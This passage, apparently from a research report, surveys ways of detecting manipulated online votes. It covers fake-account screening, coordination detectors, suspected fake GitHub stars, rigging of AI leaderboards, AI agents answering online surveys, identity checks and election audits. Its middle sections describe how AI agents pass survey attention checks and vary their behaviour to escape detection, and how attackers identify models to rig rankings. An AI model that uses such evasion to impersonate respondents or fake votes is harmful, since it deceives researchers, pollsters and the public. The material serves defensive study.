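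The two sides disagree less about small contests. Stark and Xie consider a contest with 4,470 voters in which an attacker alters 23 ballots. Even if auditors could check real voters' ballots at random, they would need to check 546 for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. Wallach objects that an earlier example of this kind was "cherry-picked", since large counties have the most reason to buy these machines. But large counties also hold small contests. In Wallach's own example, an attacker alters 400 ballots in a Harris County city contest with about 9,000 voters. Three hundred tests spread across the county would have only about a 10% chance of catching the attack.

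For such contests, Wallach would also track spoiled ballots and send more auditors wherever the number rose. If people normally spoil 1% of ballots and 10% of affected voters report an error, malicious software could move the margin by about 3.6 points in a 9,000-vote contest before the number of spoiled ballots left its normal range. In a contest with 1.2 million votes, the limit would be 0.3 points. Both limits make the method look more sensitive than it is, because an attack of exactly that size would set off the alarm only about half the time.

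Live testing therefore seems worthwhile for catching crude or widespread attacks in large counties. But Stark and Xie make the stronger argument about assurance, because tests that find no errors cannot establish that the right candidate won a close or small contest. In 2022, they knew of no jurisdiction that had done live testing of this kind.

### Fake votes have no victims

Voters' reports do not help detect added votes. In the race that should end 51,000 to 49,000, an operator could produce a tie by adding 2,000 fake votes for the second candidate. This takes twice as many votes as switching, because each fake vote raises that candidate's total without lowering the leader's. But all 100,000 genuine votes are still correct, so no voter has an error to report.

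In the formula, f is zero for the genuine voters, so the first term disappears and raising d from 6.6% to 100% has no effect. With a false report rate of 0.1%, staff would receive about 100 reports whether or not anyone had added fake votes. A site that responded to an attack by urging users to check their own votes could easily receive more false reports and no true ones.

If an operator votes in a real person's name or takes over a real account, that person could complain. No such person exists when the operator invents identities, so staff have to look for the fake accounts themselves. Users may still become suspicious of the total, as viewers of *Produce X 101* did, but they need to see a pattern.

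### Screening a million accounts

Suppose a site has 1 million accounts, 1% of them fake, and its software catches 90% of the fake accounts but wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones.

| | Accounts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Genuine | 990,000 | 9,900 | 980,100 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 18,900 | 981,100 |

The software is right about 99% of genuine accounts, yet more than half of the accounts it flags are genuine, because there are 99 genuine accounts for every fake one. If the site suspended every flagged account, it would shut out 9,900 real people and leave 1,000 fake accounts free to vote.

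The same software would be right in about 91% of its flags on a site where 10% of accounts were fake, but in only about 8% where 0.1% were fake. A site therefore can't work out how many flags to believe just from a supplier's claim that its software catches 90% of fake accounts.

Staff also can't tell from the total number of flags whether a site is under attack unless they know the software's false alarm rate. At a rate of 1%, the software would flag 10,000 genuine accounts on a site with no fakes. If the rate were 2%, it would flag 20,000, more than it would at 1% on the site with 10,000 fakes.

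The flags are more useful if staff use them to choose accounts for a second check. If that check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, 8,100 fake accounts and only 99 genuine ones would fail both. In practice, the mistakes are likely to overlap. For example, if both checks count a new account as a warning sign, a genuine newcomer who fails the first will often fail the second.

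## Detecting fake voters and checking that voters are human

A site's staff can look for fake voters by checking for accounts that behave too much alike or by asking users to prove they are human.

### Accounts that vote together

A coordination detector is software that looks for accounts acting together more often than independent people would. It needs a log of which account acted on which item, and when. It uses the log to measure how similar each pair of accounts is, for example by counting the posts that both upvoted. It links pairs whose similarity is far above what two unconnected people would produce, then groups the linked accounts into clusters. Staff then review the clusters.

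Suppose 1,000 posts appear on a site in a week, and accounts A and B each upvote 20 of them. If both chose posts at random, they would share 0.4 posts on average (20 × 20 / 1,000), and the chance of sharing eight or more would be about 1 in 1.7 billion. A site with 10,000 accounts has about 50 million pairs of accounts. If every account voted this way, about 23,000 pairs would share at least four posts by chance, but probably none would share eight or more.

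Real people do not vote at random, though. If A and B both read only a gardening community that had 50 posts that week, their expected overlap is 20 × 20 / 50, or eight. An overlap of eight, which was very strong evidence of coordination under the first assumption, is therefore no evidence of it here. A detector has to allow for shared interests and for popular posts that everybody votes on.

Timing can help separate the two explanations. Suppose that when two gardeners upvote the same post, they do so within five minutes of each other 5% of the time. The chance of this happening on all eight posts is 0.05^8, or about one in 26 billion, if the timing of each vote is independent of the others. The timing would not be independent for two friends who read the site on the same train every morning.

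People also coordinate openly, for example when a campaign asks its supporters to vote. Schroeder and colleagues point out that genuine grassroots activity often comes in bursts, which makes it hard to distinguish from the work of a single operator. A cluster shows that some accounts acted together, but it doesn't prove that one person controls them, so staff need to review it before banning anyone.

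### Suspected fake stars on GitHub

GitHub is the main site for developing open-source software. Users can give a project, called a repository, a star, and programmers often look at the number of stars when they choose software. About a dozen sellers sell stars. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) presents a fake-star detector called StarScout and applies it to public records of 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024.

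StarScout looks for two patterns. One is an account that stars a single repository and does almost nothing else. The other is a group of at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories in which every repository received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days. The researchers argue that sellers cannot easily avoid both, because sellers promise to deliver stars by a certain date and so must either use new accounts for each order or repeatedly use the same accounts together.

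The software flagged six million stars, most of them because of the second pattern. Some were for popular repositories whose owners had probably not bought any, since fake accounts also star well-known projects to look normal. StarScout therefore kept only repositories where suspected fakes made up more than half of the stars in some month and more than a tenth of the total. That left 18,617 repositories and about 301,000 accounts.

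To measure how much StarScout misses, the researchers needed stars they knew were fake, so they used a network of accounts already exposed for promoting malware. They chose not to buy stars because the money would have gone to the sellers. StarScout caught 688 of the network's 847 repositories (81%) and 11,903 of its 15,672 accounts (76%). These rates are for one large campaign, in which every repository had more than 50 stars from the network. A project that bought only 30 stars would fall below StarScout's threshold.

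The false alarm rate is harder to establish because nobody can tell whether a star is genuine by looking at it. The researchers instead checked how many of the flagged repositories and accounts had since disappeared from GitHub. About 90% of the flagged repositories had disappeared, compared with 5% of a random sample, as had 57% of the flagged accounts, compared with 4% of a random sample.

This evidence is encouraging but indirect. Many of the deleted repositories had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, so GitHub may have removed them for reasons unrelated to their stars. The 43% of flagged accounts that remained could be StarScout's mistakes or fakes that GitHub had missed. The researchers examined some of the more active accounts by hand and could not always tell from the profiles whether real people were running them.

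Hao He and colleagues conclude that StarScout's evidence does not justify punishing anyone unless private data, such as IP addresses, supports it. Even if 99% of the flagged repositories had bought stars, the remaining 1% would be more than 180 innocent repositories.

Fake stars never made up more than about 1% of all stars in a month. But 17% of the repositories that received at least 50 stars in July 2024 had a suspected fake-star campaign. A small share of fakes can distort many individual counts if sellers concentrate them.

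### Rigged votes on AI leaderboards

Public leaderboards of AI models influence customers and investors, which gives developers a reason to cheat. On Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, a user types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into a ranking with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each AI model a score so that the probability of voters preferring model A to model B is:

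e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Here *a* and *b* are the two scores. If they are equal, each model should win half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, A should win 73% of the time.

Hiding the models' names is supposed to stop people from voting for a favourite. But *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that software could recognise a chosen model from its replies more than 95% of the time. The researchers worked with the site's developers and ran their attacks on a simulation of the leaderboard built from real past votes. Moving a leading model up one place took roughly 300 to 1,200 fake votes, out of about 1.7 million in total.

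Their detector compares each account with the normal pattern of voting, not with other accounts. It uses past votes to estimate how often ordinary users choose each model. It then multiplies the probabilities of all of a user's votes and flags the user if fewer than 1% of simulated honest users have a voting history that unlikely. For example, if ordinary users choose a model in 30% of its matches, the chance of one choosing it ten times out of ten is 0.3^10, or about six in a million.

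The 1% threshold sets the false alarm rate in advance only if honest users have similar preferences. Someone who always asks about Korean poetry may have good reasons to prefer an unpopular model, so the software would be more likely to flag them.

The test caught simulated riggers who voted at random in matches that did not involve their favourite, but not those who voted like everyone else in those matches. The researchers then tried publishing a slightly inaccurate leaderboard so that they could identify anyone who copied it. This works on the same principle as Reddit's fuzzing and has a similar drawback. Adding more noise caught more riggers but made the ranking less accurate for everybody else.

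*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested several defences in a similar simulation. Suspending users who gave the same answer in 100 matches in a row removed 80% of the gain from one crude form of rigging. The statistical test worked against some subtler forms, but when riggers also cast ordinary votes, its detection rate fell to about 20% and they kept most of their gain. Another defence discarded votes that contradicted the expected result, but the best rigging strategies still raised a model by at least six places. Such a filter also discards honest votes from people who disagree with the majority.

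In both studies, the researchers created the fake votes themselves, so they knew which votes were fake. But those votes reflected how the researchers imagined riggers would behave. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no real attempt to rig the leaderboard, so the detectors could not be tested on one.

More recent work suggests that detectors need to look beyond votes for the favoured model. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used more than 100,000 public LMArena votes on 55 models. They raised a model's rank by up to 20 places. Many of the votes that produced this rise were in matches between other models, because a model's rank also depends on how its rivals do. Gains of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes.

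Adding copies of real votes on prompts in a language that a model handled well also raised the model's rank. Such votes can be completely honest, so a detector that looks for insincere preferences would find little. Detecting this kind of manipulation would require checking whether an unusual share of the prompts came from one narrow area.

Failing to detect a few fake votes can matter when models are nearly tied. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes can change the order at the top. Those are the most influential votes, and removing the same number at random would usually have much less effect.

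### AI agents in online surveys

Many pollsters and academics recruit people through online panels, which pay members to answer questions. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent built to show how easily a machine could answer these surveys. The agent took on an invented person's age, education and politics, and remembered its earlier answers.

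Westwood gave the agent 20 standard attention checks, 300 times each. These are questions designed to catch careless people and simple bots, for example by telling respondents to select a particular answer. The agent made ten errors in 6,000 attempts, so the checks detected it 0.2% of the time. Westwood built the agent, so every response was known to be automated, but the experiment had no human participants and so did not measure a false alarm rate.

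Even a few such respondents could change the result of a close poll. Westwood examined seven national polls, averaging 1,599 respondents each, from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead.

A larger study has since shown that other tests can catch such agents. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, included 12 tests in one survey. To be sure that some respondents were human, they had 211 people complete the survey in person. They also gave it to AI agents, including three commercial products, and to members of seven online panels.

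Seven of the 12 tests were of no use, because either almost all the agents passed or many of the humans failed. The other five worked well:

- One measured typing and flagged people who typed unusually fast or evenly, used too few keystrokes or pasted text in ways that people rarely do.
- Another set a task that is easy for an AI system and very hard for a person.
- Two hid instructions in transparent text, which software reads and people do not see.
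- The last was reCAPTCHA, Google's tool for recognising automated visitors.

| Respondents | Number | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| People taking the survey in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

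All the commercial agents failed the tests when they worked alone, even with an improved version of Westwood's instructions. Six agents that outside experts had built to escape detection, without knowing what the tests were, also failed. Typing alone was enough to identify all of these agents without flagging any of the 211 people.

The 2.4% false alarm rate is slightly optimistic because Zhang and colleagues chose the five tests partly for how few of these same 211 people had failed them. A new group would probably do a little worse. The people in the room also had a research assistant nearby, whereas someone at home might look up an answer or paste in text.

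If people online failed the tests as rarely as those in the room, and the tests caught every AI agent, then about 40% of MTurk respondents and about 4% of Prolific respondents were agents. It is doubtful that people online failed so rarely, and the difference between Prolific respondents and the people in the room was small enough to be due to chance.

The tests also have limits as a defence. Zhang and colleagues gave one expert full knowledge of the tests and the chance to practise, and the expert's agent passed every test it faced (the expert did not try to get past reCAPTCHA). The agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run to earn $1. That would deter someone who fills in surveys for money, but not someone who wants to change the result of a national poll and needs only 50 respondents.

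Another study found far fewer fakes. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. In a test, it correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and all 124 completed by people. Prolific paid for the study and employs its lead author. Westwood objected that nobody outside the company can test the detector. The study used only participants with good records, which may partly explain the difference from Zhang's results.

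Both studies single out MTurk, but not everything that fails a test is an AI agent. The responses that Prolific's detector flagged were poor, while modern chatbots did better than people on the same questions, which suggests that the flagged responses came from older automated scripts. Litman traced some other apparent bots to people abroad who spoke little English and were answering for the money, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*.

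People can sometimes notice that something is wrong without a detector. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that opened in September 2025 and was expected to draw about 60 responses. It had 32 after three weeks, and then the total jumped to 2,334 in the fourth. The researchers suspected that AI had produced most of the responses. They could tell from the surge that the data were bad, but they still had to work out which responses came from real people.

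### What adaptive agents cannot easily hide

Coordination detectors depend on repetition. In the GitHub study, accounts showed the second pattern only if they starred the same repositories within the same month. Schroeder and colleagues warn that AI agents can avoid such repetition by varying what they write and when they act.

Examining accounts one at a time may not help either. The team that simulated Reddit discussions (He and colleagues) argues that each agent's behaviour can look normal while their combined effect is coordinated. A few very active agents can also produce the same shift in opinion as many quiet ones, so investigators can't tell from the shift alone what kind of campaign caused it. The agents may also have left by the time anyone investigates, so a site that deletes its activity logs too soon may have nothing to examine.

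But however differently an operator's 300 agents behave, their accounts must all vote for the same post to give it 300 extra votes. One shared vote isn't evidence that the accounts are working together, because honest users voted for that post too. If the same accounts also vote for the operator's next 20 posts, the overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence, even when the votes are hours apart. The operator can avoid this by using new accounts each time, but new accounts cost money and have no history.

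Westwood's critics argue mainly from account history. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) objects that the agent passed isolated checks but never had to join a panel, build up a record and go unnoticed over many surveys. Panels compare members' behaviour over time and check the devices they use. One of the critics works for Prolific and another has advised it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Their objection is still reasonable, because Westwood's experiment didn't test those defences, but the objection is not evidence that they work.

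Payment and network data can connect accounts whose behaviour has nothing in common. If a panel pays 40 members into the same bank account, it has a good reason to investigate them all, whatever they answered. A shared internet connection is weaker evidence, because everyone in a student residence may use the same one.

Usually only the company that runs the site holds this information. Outside researchers can find suspicious patterns in public data, as they did on GitHub, but they can seldom confirm who is responsible. The public cannot check a company's claim to have found few fakes in its private data. Schroeder and colleagues propose independent audits of platforms' detectors. They also propose requiring platforms to tell users promptly when software has flagged their account, so that those flagged by mistake can object.

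Zhang's typing test worked on survey respondents but may not work on voting sites. Someone who votes by clicking an arrow leaves almost nothing to analyse, compared with the hundreds of keystrokes in a respondent's written paragraph.

### Asking users to prove they are human

Instead of inferring who is behind an account, a site can ask for proof. The aim is usually to make extra accounts expensive. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* expresses the cost of an attack as:

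(N / m) × cost per account + N × cost per action + cost of preparation

Here N is the number of actions the attacker needs and m is the number the site allows per account, with N / m rounded up. In the paper's simulation, moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes. Because the model seldom came up, the attacker had to go through about 206,000 matches to cast them. If the site allowed 50 matches per account, the attacker would need 4,120 accounts. These would cost $4,120 at a hypothetical price of $1 each, or $82,400 at $20 each. An attacker who also votes in matches without the target model, as in Fleisig's experiments, would waste fewer matches and need fewer accounts.

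How much a check raises the price depends on what it proves.

| Check | What the user proves | Accounts one person can open |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Control of a number | One for each number they can obtain |
| Passkey or face scan on the user's own device | Someone unlocked a device | Many |
| Government document | A legal identity | One, if the site remembers which documents it has seen |
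| Personhood credential | Being a distinct human | One per site |

A passkey is a login key stored on a phone or computer, which the owner unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. It stops a script that has no device to unlock, but one person can create passkeys for many accounts.

A personhood credential is meant to limit people to one account without revealing who they are. An issuer first checks that someone is a real person who has not already received a credential, for example by examining a document or scanning an iris. The issuer then puts the credential on the person's phone. When the person joins a site, the phone sends a mathematical proof that it holds a valid credential, along with a code unique to that person and that site. If the person tries to open a second account there, the phone sends the same code and the site can refuse. Another site receives a different code, so the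 two sites cannot tell that they share a user.

Reddit announced its own plan for dealing with bots on 25 March 2026. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) reports that Reddit would label permitted automated accounts, keep removing spam and check that selected users were human. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* adds that the checks would be rare, that signs of automated behaviour would trigger them, and that Reddit might restrict accounts that failed. For these checks, Reddit started with passkeys and face recognition on users' own devices.

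Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, acknowledged that a passkey shows only that a human probably did something, not that each account belongs to a different person. He spoke more favourably of services such as World ID, which is best known for scanning irises and can confirm that someone is a distinct individual without needing a name or government document. He called document checks the least private and least preferred option, although Slashdot reports that age-verification laws in some countries and US states may require them.

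According to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026), Reddit went further in October 2026 and now plans to require everyone to log in even to read the site, partly to reduce automated traffic. This may keep out software that copies pages, but it changes little for fake voters, who already needed accounts to vote.

Other sites have chosen different checks. Digg, which closed that March, had planned to combine several weaker signs of authenticity. Chatbot Arena's developers were adding logins and reCAPTCHA in early 2025. Prolific advertises that it has checked every participant's identity documents.

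### Verified accounts that still mislead

Even a perfect check at registration shows only who opened the account. The owner may later sell it, rent it out or lose it to a thief. Litman found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold MTurk worker IDs. Schroeder and colleagues suggest asking users to verify themselves again periodically. This would help against stolen accounts, but not if the owner is willing to pass the check for a buyer.

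A real person may also let an AI agent do the work. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Some may have been using a translator or pasting their own notes, so the 45% figure does not measure AI use. An identity check could not have distinguished these participants from those using AI, because all of them were presumably who they said they were.

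Agents are also harder to detect by their behaviour when a person helps them. Zhang's five tests detected one commercial agent, ChatGPT Atlas, every time it worked alone but in only 67% of runs when a person assisted it. The researchers think a flaw in the survey's design may have lowered that figure.

Whether it is wrong to delegate voting to an AI agent depends on the purpose of the vote. Reddit does not forbid users to write posts with AI, though individual communities may. If someone tells an agent which posts they like and it votes accordingly, the total still reflects that person's preferences. If 500 people each accept a few dollars to let an operator's agent use their accounts, the total is false even though every account is verified. But the operator still has to find and pay 500 people, any of whom could reveal the scheme.

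### Who gets shut out

Identity checks also stop some honest people from voting. Schroeder and colleagues note that millions of people online have no identity documents, that biometric checks put privacy at risk, and that rules requiring real names endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. The people who drop out probably differ from those who still vote, so a check that removes fake votes can also make the remaining votes less representative. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* adds that people may behave differently when they have to log in and no longer feel anonymous.

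The number of genuine users a site loses depends heavily on how many people it checks. The site in the earlier example had 990,000 genuine accounts and 10,000 fake ones. If 5% of genuine users could not or would not complete a check, the site would lose 49,500 real people by checking everyone, about five for every fake account. It would lose only 495 by checking just the 18,900 accounts that its software had flagged, 9,900 of which were genuine, but the 1,000 fake accounts that the software had missed would go unchecked.

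Selective checks therefore seem better for an ordinary forum, where a few false votes do limited harm and many people have good reasons to stay anonymous. They also harm wrongly flagged users less than a ban would, because most of those users can clear themselves. Checking everyone is easier to justify for a vote on how to spend public money, as long as people without documents or a smartphone have another way to take part.

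A personhood credential could reduce the conflict between security and anonymity, since the site would learn only that each voter is a different human. But this moves the problem to the issuer, which must recognise people who apply twice and protect the data it needs to do so. If a government or criminal corrupted the issuer, it might create thousands of valid credentials for people who do not exist, and every site that relied on those credentials would count the votes as genuine.

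## Records and random audits that let people check a count

Even if every account belongs to a different person, whoever runs a vote can miscount or alter it. Election researchers have developed two ways to catch this that don't depend on someone noticing a problem by chance. In a risk-limiting audit, officials compare randomly drawn paper ballots with the reported result. End-to-end verifiable voting lets voters check that a public list includes their votes, and anyone check that the total was correctly calculated from the list.

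### A random draw from the ballot box

Lindeman and Stark (2012) describe a risk-limiting audit as a recount that stops once the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. Officials first choose a risk limit, which is the largest chance that the audit will stop before a full hand count if the reported winner actually lost. With a 10% risk limit, a wrong outcome has at least a 90% chance of triggering a full hand count, which would correct it. The 10% is not the chance that a winner who passes the audit actually lost. The audit can't change a correct result, because only a full hand count can overturn the reported outcome.

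The most efficient version, a comparison audit, requires a record of how the voting system read each ballot. It works as follows:

1. Officials confirm that they have all the paper ballots, that nobody has tampered with them, and that they know where to find each one.
2. Auditors draw a ballot at random, read it by hand and compare it with the system's record of that ballot.
3. They stop if they have checked enough ballots, given the errors found so far. Otherwise they draw another.
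4. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the reported result.

At a 10% risk limit, the auditors can stop after n ballots if:

n ≥ (4.8 + 1.4 × o₁ + 7 × o₂) / m

Here m is the winner's lead divided by the number of ballots, o₁ is the number of errors that inflated the lead by one vote, and o₂ is the number that inflated it by two, as when the system counts a vote for the loser as a vote for the winner. The full rule also gives some credit for errors that took votes from the winner.

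In Lindeman and Stark's example, people cast 10,000 ballots, and the reported winner beat the runner-up by 4,000 votes to 3,500. The lead is 5% of the ballots, so the auditors can stop after checking 96 ballots (4.8 / 0.05) if they find no errors. If the reported winner actually lost, the system must have misread at least 250 ballots, or one in 40, to produce a 500-vote lead. The chance that 96 randomly drawn ballots would include none of the misread ones is (39/40)^96, or about 9%, just under the risk limit.

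If the auditors find one switched vote, they have to check 236 ballots instead of 96. If the system had switched one ballot in 40, they would find another switched vote about every 40 ballots, and each one would add 140 ballots to the number they have to check, so the audit would usually go on to a full hand count.

In 2012, no federally certified American voting system reported how it read each individual ballot. A ballot-polling audit can work without those readings because it needs only the reported result. Auditors draw ballots at random until the winner's lead in the sample is convincing. They can expect to draw about 120 ballots if the winner has 60% of the vote, and 3,860 if the winner has 52%. The size of the electorate hardly affects these numbers. Lindeman and Stark calculate that about 97 ballots, out of 13.7 million, could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 victory in California.

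### What the audit takes on trust

An audit can only be as reliable as the paper records it checks. Lindeman and Stark warn that an audit may be "mere theater" without convincing evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots.

Audits can't catch every change a ballot-marking device makes to a vote. Some of these devices print the voter's choices twice, as text for the voter and as a barcode for the scanner. Malicious software could print the right text and the wrong barcode, which voters would have almost no chance of noticing. Adler points out that a risk-limiting audit would probably correct the outcome in this case, because auditors read the text. But if the text is wrong and the voter misses it, the audit will confirm the wrong result.

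Audits can also fail because paper records are missing. A system proposed for American military voters overseas would send each vote over the internet and mail a paper copy. *An Internet Voting System Fatally Flawed in Creative New Ways* (2024) objects that the electronic votes would decide the winner, while audits and recounts would use only the paper copies that arrived in time. Such an audit could not check an electronic vote whose paper copy was late or lost, and someone who altered a vote could also try to delay the paper copy.

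### A receipt that does not reveal the vote

End-to-end verifiable voting lets voters and outsiders check an election instead of trusting officials and their software. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) lists three checks. Voters can check that the system recorded their choices correctly ("cast as intended") and that this record reached the count ("collected as cast"). Anyone can check that the total includes every properly formed vote collected ("tallied as collected"). Benaloh writes in *End-to-end verifiability* (2015) that voters can leave these checks to others they trust.

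A plain receipt showing the vote would be easier to check, but the voter could sell it, or an employer could demand to see it. Elections use secret ballots to prevent this. According to *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), the modern secret ballot began in the Australian colonies in 1856 with identical ballot papers, because the size and style of papers printed by the parties had revealed how people voted.

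In a typical end-to-end system, a machine encrypts the voter's choices and prints a code derived from the encrypted record. The code reveals nothing about the vote. The voter can then either cast the ballot or challenge it. If the voter challenges it, the machine must show what it encrypted, and the voter starts again with a new ballot. The machine has to print the code before the voter chooses, so it can't be programmed to alter only the ballots that won't be challenged. Wallach wants auditors to test ballot-marking devices during elections, an idea he traces to this challenge, which Benaloh devised.

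Officials then publish all the encrypted votes with their codes, and voters can look for their own. A common method counts the votes without decrypting any single one. It encrypts each vote v as a number containing g^v, where g is a fixed public number, and multiplies the encrypted votes together. If three people vote 1, 0 and 1 on a proposal, the product contains g^1 × g^0 × g^1 = g^2, so the proposal has two votes. A random factor hides each person's vote, and several trustees have to cooperate to remove the combined factor from the product. They publish a mathematical proof that they did so correctly. Each ballot also includes a proof that its vote is 0 or 1, because otherwise one voter could submit 500.

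*Secure and Verifiable Electronic Voting in Practice* (Burton, Culnane and Schneider, 2015) describes a different design, which the Australian state of Victoria used for some voters in its 2014 election. Each voter received a list of candidates in a random order, ranked the candidates on a tablet, and got a receipt with the rankings but no names. After comparing the two papers, the voter destroyed the list and kept the receipt. Nobody could tell from the receipt alone which candidates the rankings referred to, but the voter could look for the same rankings on a public website.

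None of these checks shows that a real, eligible person cast each vote. *RemoteVote and SAFE Vote* (2021) treats this as a separate property, eligibility verifiability, and notes that many jurisdictions provide it to some degree by publishing the names of everyone who voted. If the list has 1,000 names and the count includes 1,050 ballots, something is wrong. But if officials have added 50 false names to the list, the numbers will match, and someone will have to check the names to find the problem.

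### How many voters use the checks

In Victoria, about 40% of the voters surveyed said they were likely to look up their receipts, but Burton and colleagues counted around 150 look-ups for 1,121 votes, or about 13%. The check voters could make on the spot was more common, with about half of those surveyed saying they had compared the two papers.

Voters in College Park, Maryland, used an end-to-end system called ElectionGuard in 2023. *ElectionGuard in College Park City Elections in 2023* (Quesenbery, Baumeister and colleagues, 2024) reports that 43% of the voters interviewed planned to use their codes. The website recorded 52 successful look-ups by QR code and between 100 and 400 by hand. If each look-up came from a different voter, between 16% and 47% of the 962 in-person voters would have checked. The true share is probably lower, because one person could look up a code several times.

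Estonia and New South Wales have offered more limited checks to people who vote online. Estonia added its check after a student demonstrated software in 2011 that could block or change votes. *E-voting in Estonia* (2016) explains that the voter scans a QR code with a second device within 30 minutes of voting, and the device shows the candidate's name. RIA, the state authority that manages the system, reports in *I-voting* (2025) that nearly 10% of online voters used the check in the 2024 European election, a record.

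In New South Wales in 2015, voters could phone a service that read back their vote. Computerworld's *NSW’s eVoting system under fire* reported that 1.7% of them did so and that officials said they had found no anomalies. Vanessa Teague, a computer scientist who had examined the system, objected that the officials' claim left out callers for whom the service could find no vote. Some of them may have written down the wrong number, but the system could also have lost their votes, which a check that counts only mismatches would miss.

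Teague and Goré (2015), in *Submission to NSW JSCEM Inquiry*, report that an attacker could have manipulated votes and bypassed the phone service for checking them. People had cast about 66,000 votes before officials fixed a security hole that Teague and a colleague had found. No evidence shows whether anyone exploited it.

### How many checks are enough

If a share c of voters check their votes, and someone changes k votes without knowing who will check, the chance that at least one affected voter checks is:

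1 − (1 − c)^k

The table shows what share of voters must check to give a 95% chance of exposing a change.

| Votes changed | Share who must check, if everyone reports a mismatch | Share who must check, if half report it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52% |
| 21 | 13% | 27% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |

A modest rate of checking is therefore enough to expose a large attack but not a small one. Burton and colleagues apply this reasoning to Prahran, the closest district in the Victorian election, which the winner took by 41 votes. An attacker would have had to switch at least 21 votes to change the result, and with 13.4% of receipts looked up, the chance of exposing such an attack was about 95%. The calculation is correct, but the system took an average of only 13 votes per district, so Prahran may not have had 21 electronic votes to switch.

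Voters who check may also differ from those who don't. An attacker who could predict who would check would not change those votes. Burton and colleagues had hoped that people worried about electronic voting would be more likely to use the checks, but they found no sign of this in their survey.

Voters also need to know which checks to make. In Victoria, before using a candidate list, they could have asked officials to test whether its printed order matched the encrypted one. If the orders differed, the system would assign the voter's rankings to the wrong candidates, and the look-ups on the website could not have exposed the error. Officials did not tell voters about this test because they thought it too complicated to explain on the spot.

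The Center for Civic Design (2025), which worked on ElectionGuard's trials, says the more its staff tried to explain the cryptography, the less people understood. It advises election officials not to require anything of voters beyond the familiar steps. More than half of the voters surveyed in Victoria wrongly thought their receipt revealed their vote, which might discourage some from keeping it.

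Officials could instead make checking compulsory. The NSW Electoral Commission's *Report on the Security of the iVote System* argues they should seriously consider this for online voting, because only the voter knows what the vote should be. Critics consulted for the review replied that a sample of voters is enough to show whether the system works. They also warned that some people would misremember their rankings and raise false alarms, while others would confirm a wrong vote without reading it. The choice blindness experiments support the second warning. Compulsory checks would produce many more confirmations, but each would be weaker evidence than one from a voter who chose to check.

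If a receipt is hard to forge and its code is missing from the public list, other people can see the discrepancy. A voter who phones a service that reads back the vote and hears the wrong candidate's name has no such evidence to show them.

### What online votes could borrow

A forum or an online poll has no paper ballots and usually no list of eligible voters, so it can't copy either method directly, but it could use some of the same ideas. The table shows which of the four points of alteration each idea would cover.

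| Measure | Altered votes | Fake votes | Changed rankings | AI agents in the discussion, or a slanted summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private history of one's own votes | Yes, if it shows the record that counts | No | No | No |
| Tamper-evident public log | Yes, for changes made after logging | No | Only if the ranking formula is also public | No |
| Questions to a random sample of voters | Yes | Only votes in the names of real people | No | No |
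| Published anonymised votes | Only if users can find their own | Some suspicious patterns | Only if the ranking formula is also public | No |

A private history would give users something to check against, which helped voters a lot in the mock elections. The services in Estonia and New South Wales are the nearest real examples, but voters there cast a single important vote, so forum users would probably check less often.

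A voting history also makes votes easier to sell. *A Trustworthy Electronic Voting System for Australian Federal Elections* (2018) describes how a buyer could pay New South Wales voters for the details needed to hear their votes read back. This would work from anywhere in the world and be more reliable than a photograph of a postal ballot. On a forum, a buyer could ask to see the seller's history. The risk is smaller if users can change their votes later, because the buyer would have to keep checking.

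Even when no one is buying votes, a device that displays a vote also has access to it. *Estonian Voting Verification Mechanism Revisited* (2016) raises this objection to Estonia's check and proposes a way to avoid the problem. A site already has its users' votes, so a voting history would give the site no new information, but it would reveal those votes to anyone who picked up a user's unlocked phone.

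### Logs and published votes

A tamper-evident log makes changes visible, though it does not prevent them. Each entry includes a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the previous entry. If someone alters an old vote, its hash changes, and so do all the later ones. Outsiders can detect this by saving the latest hash and checking it against the log from time to time. They also need to compare hashes with one another, because a dishonest site could show different logs to different people.

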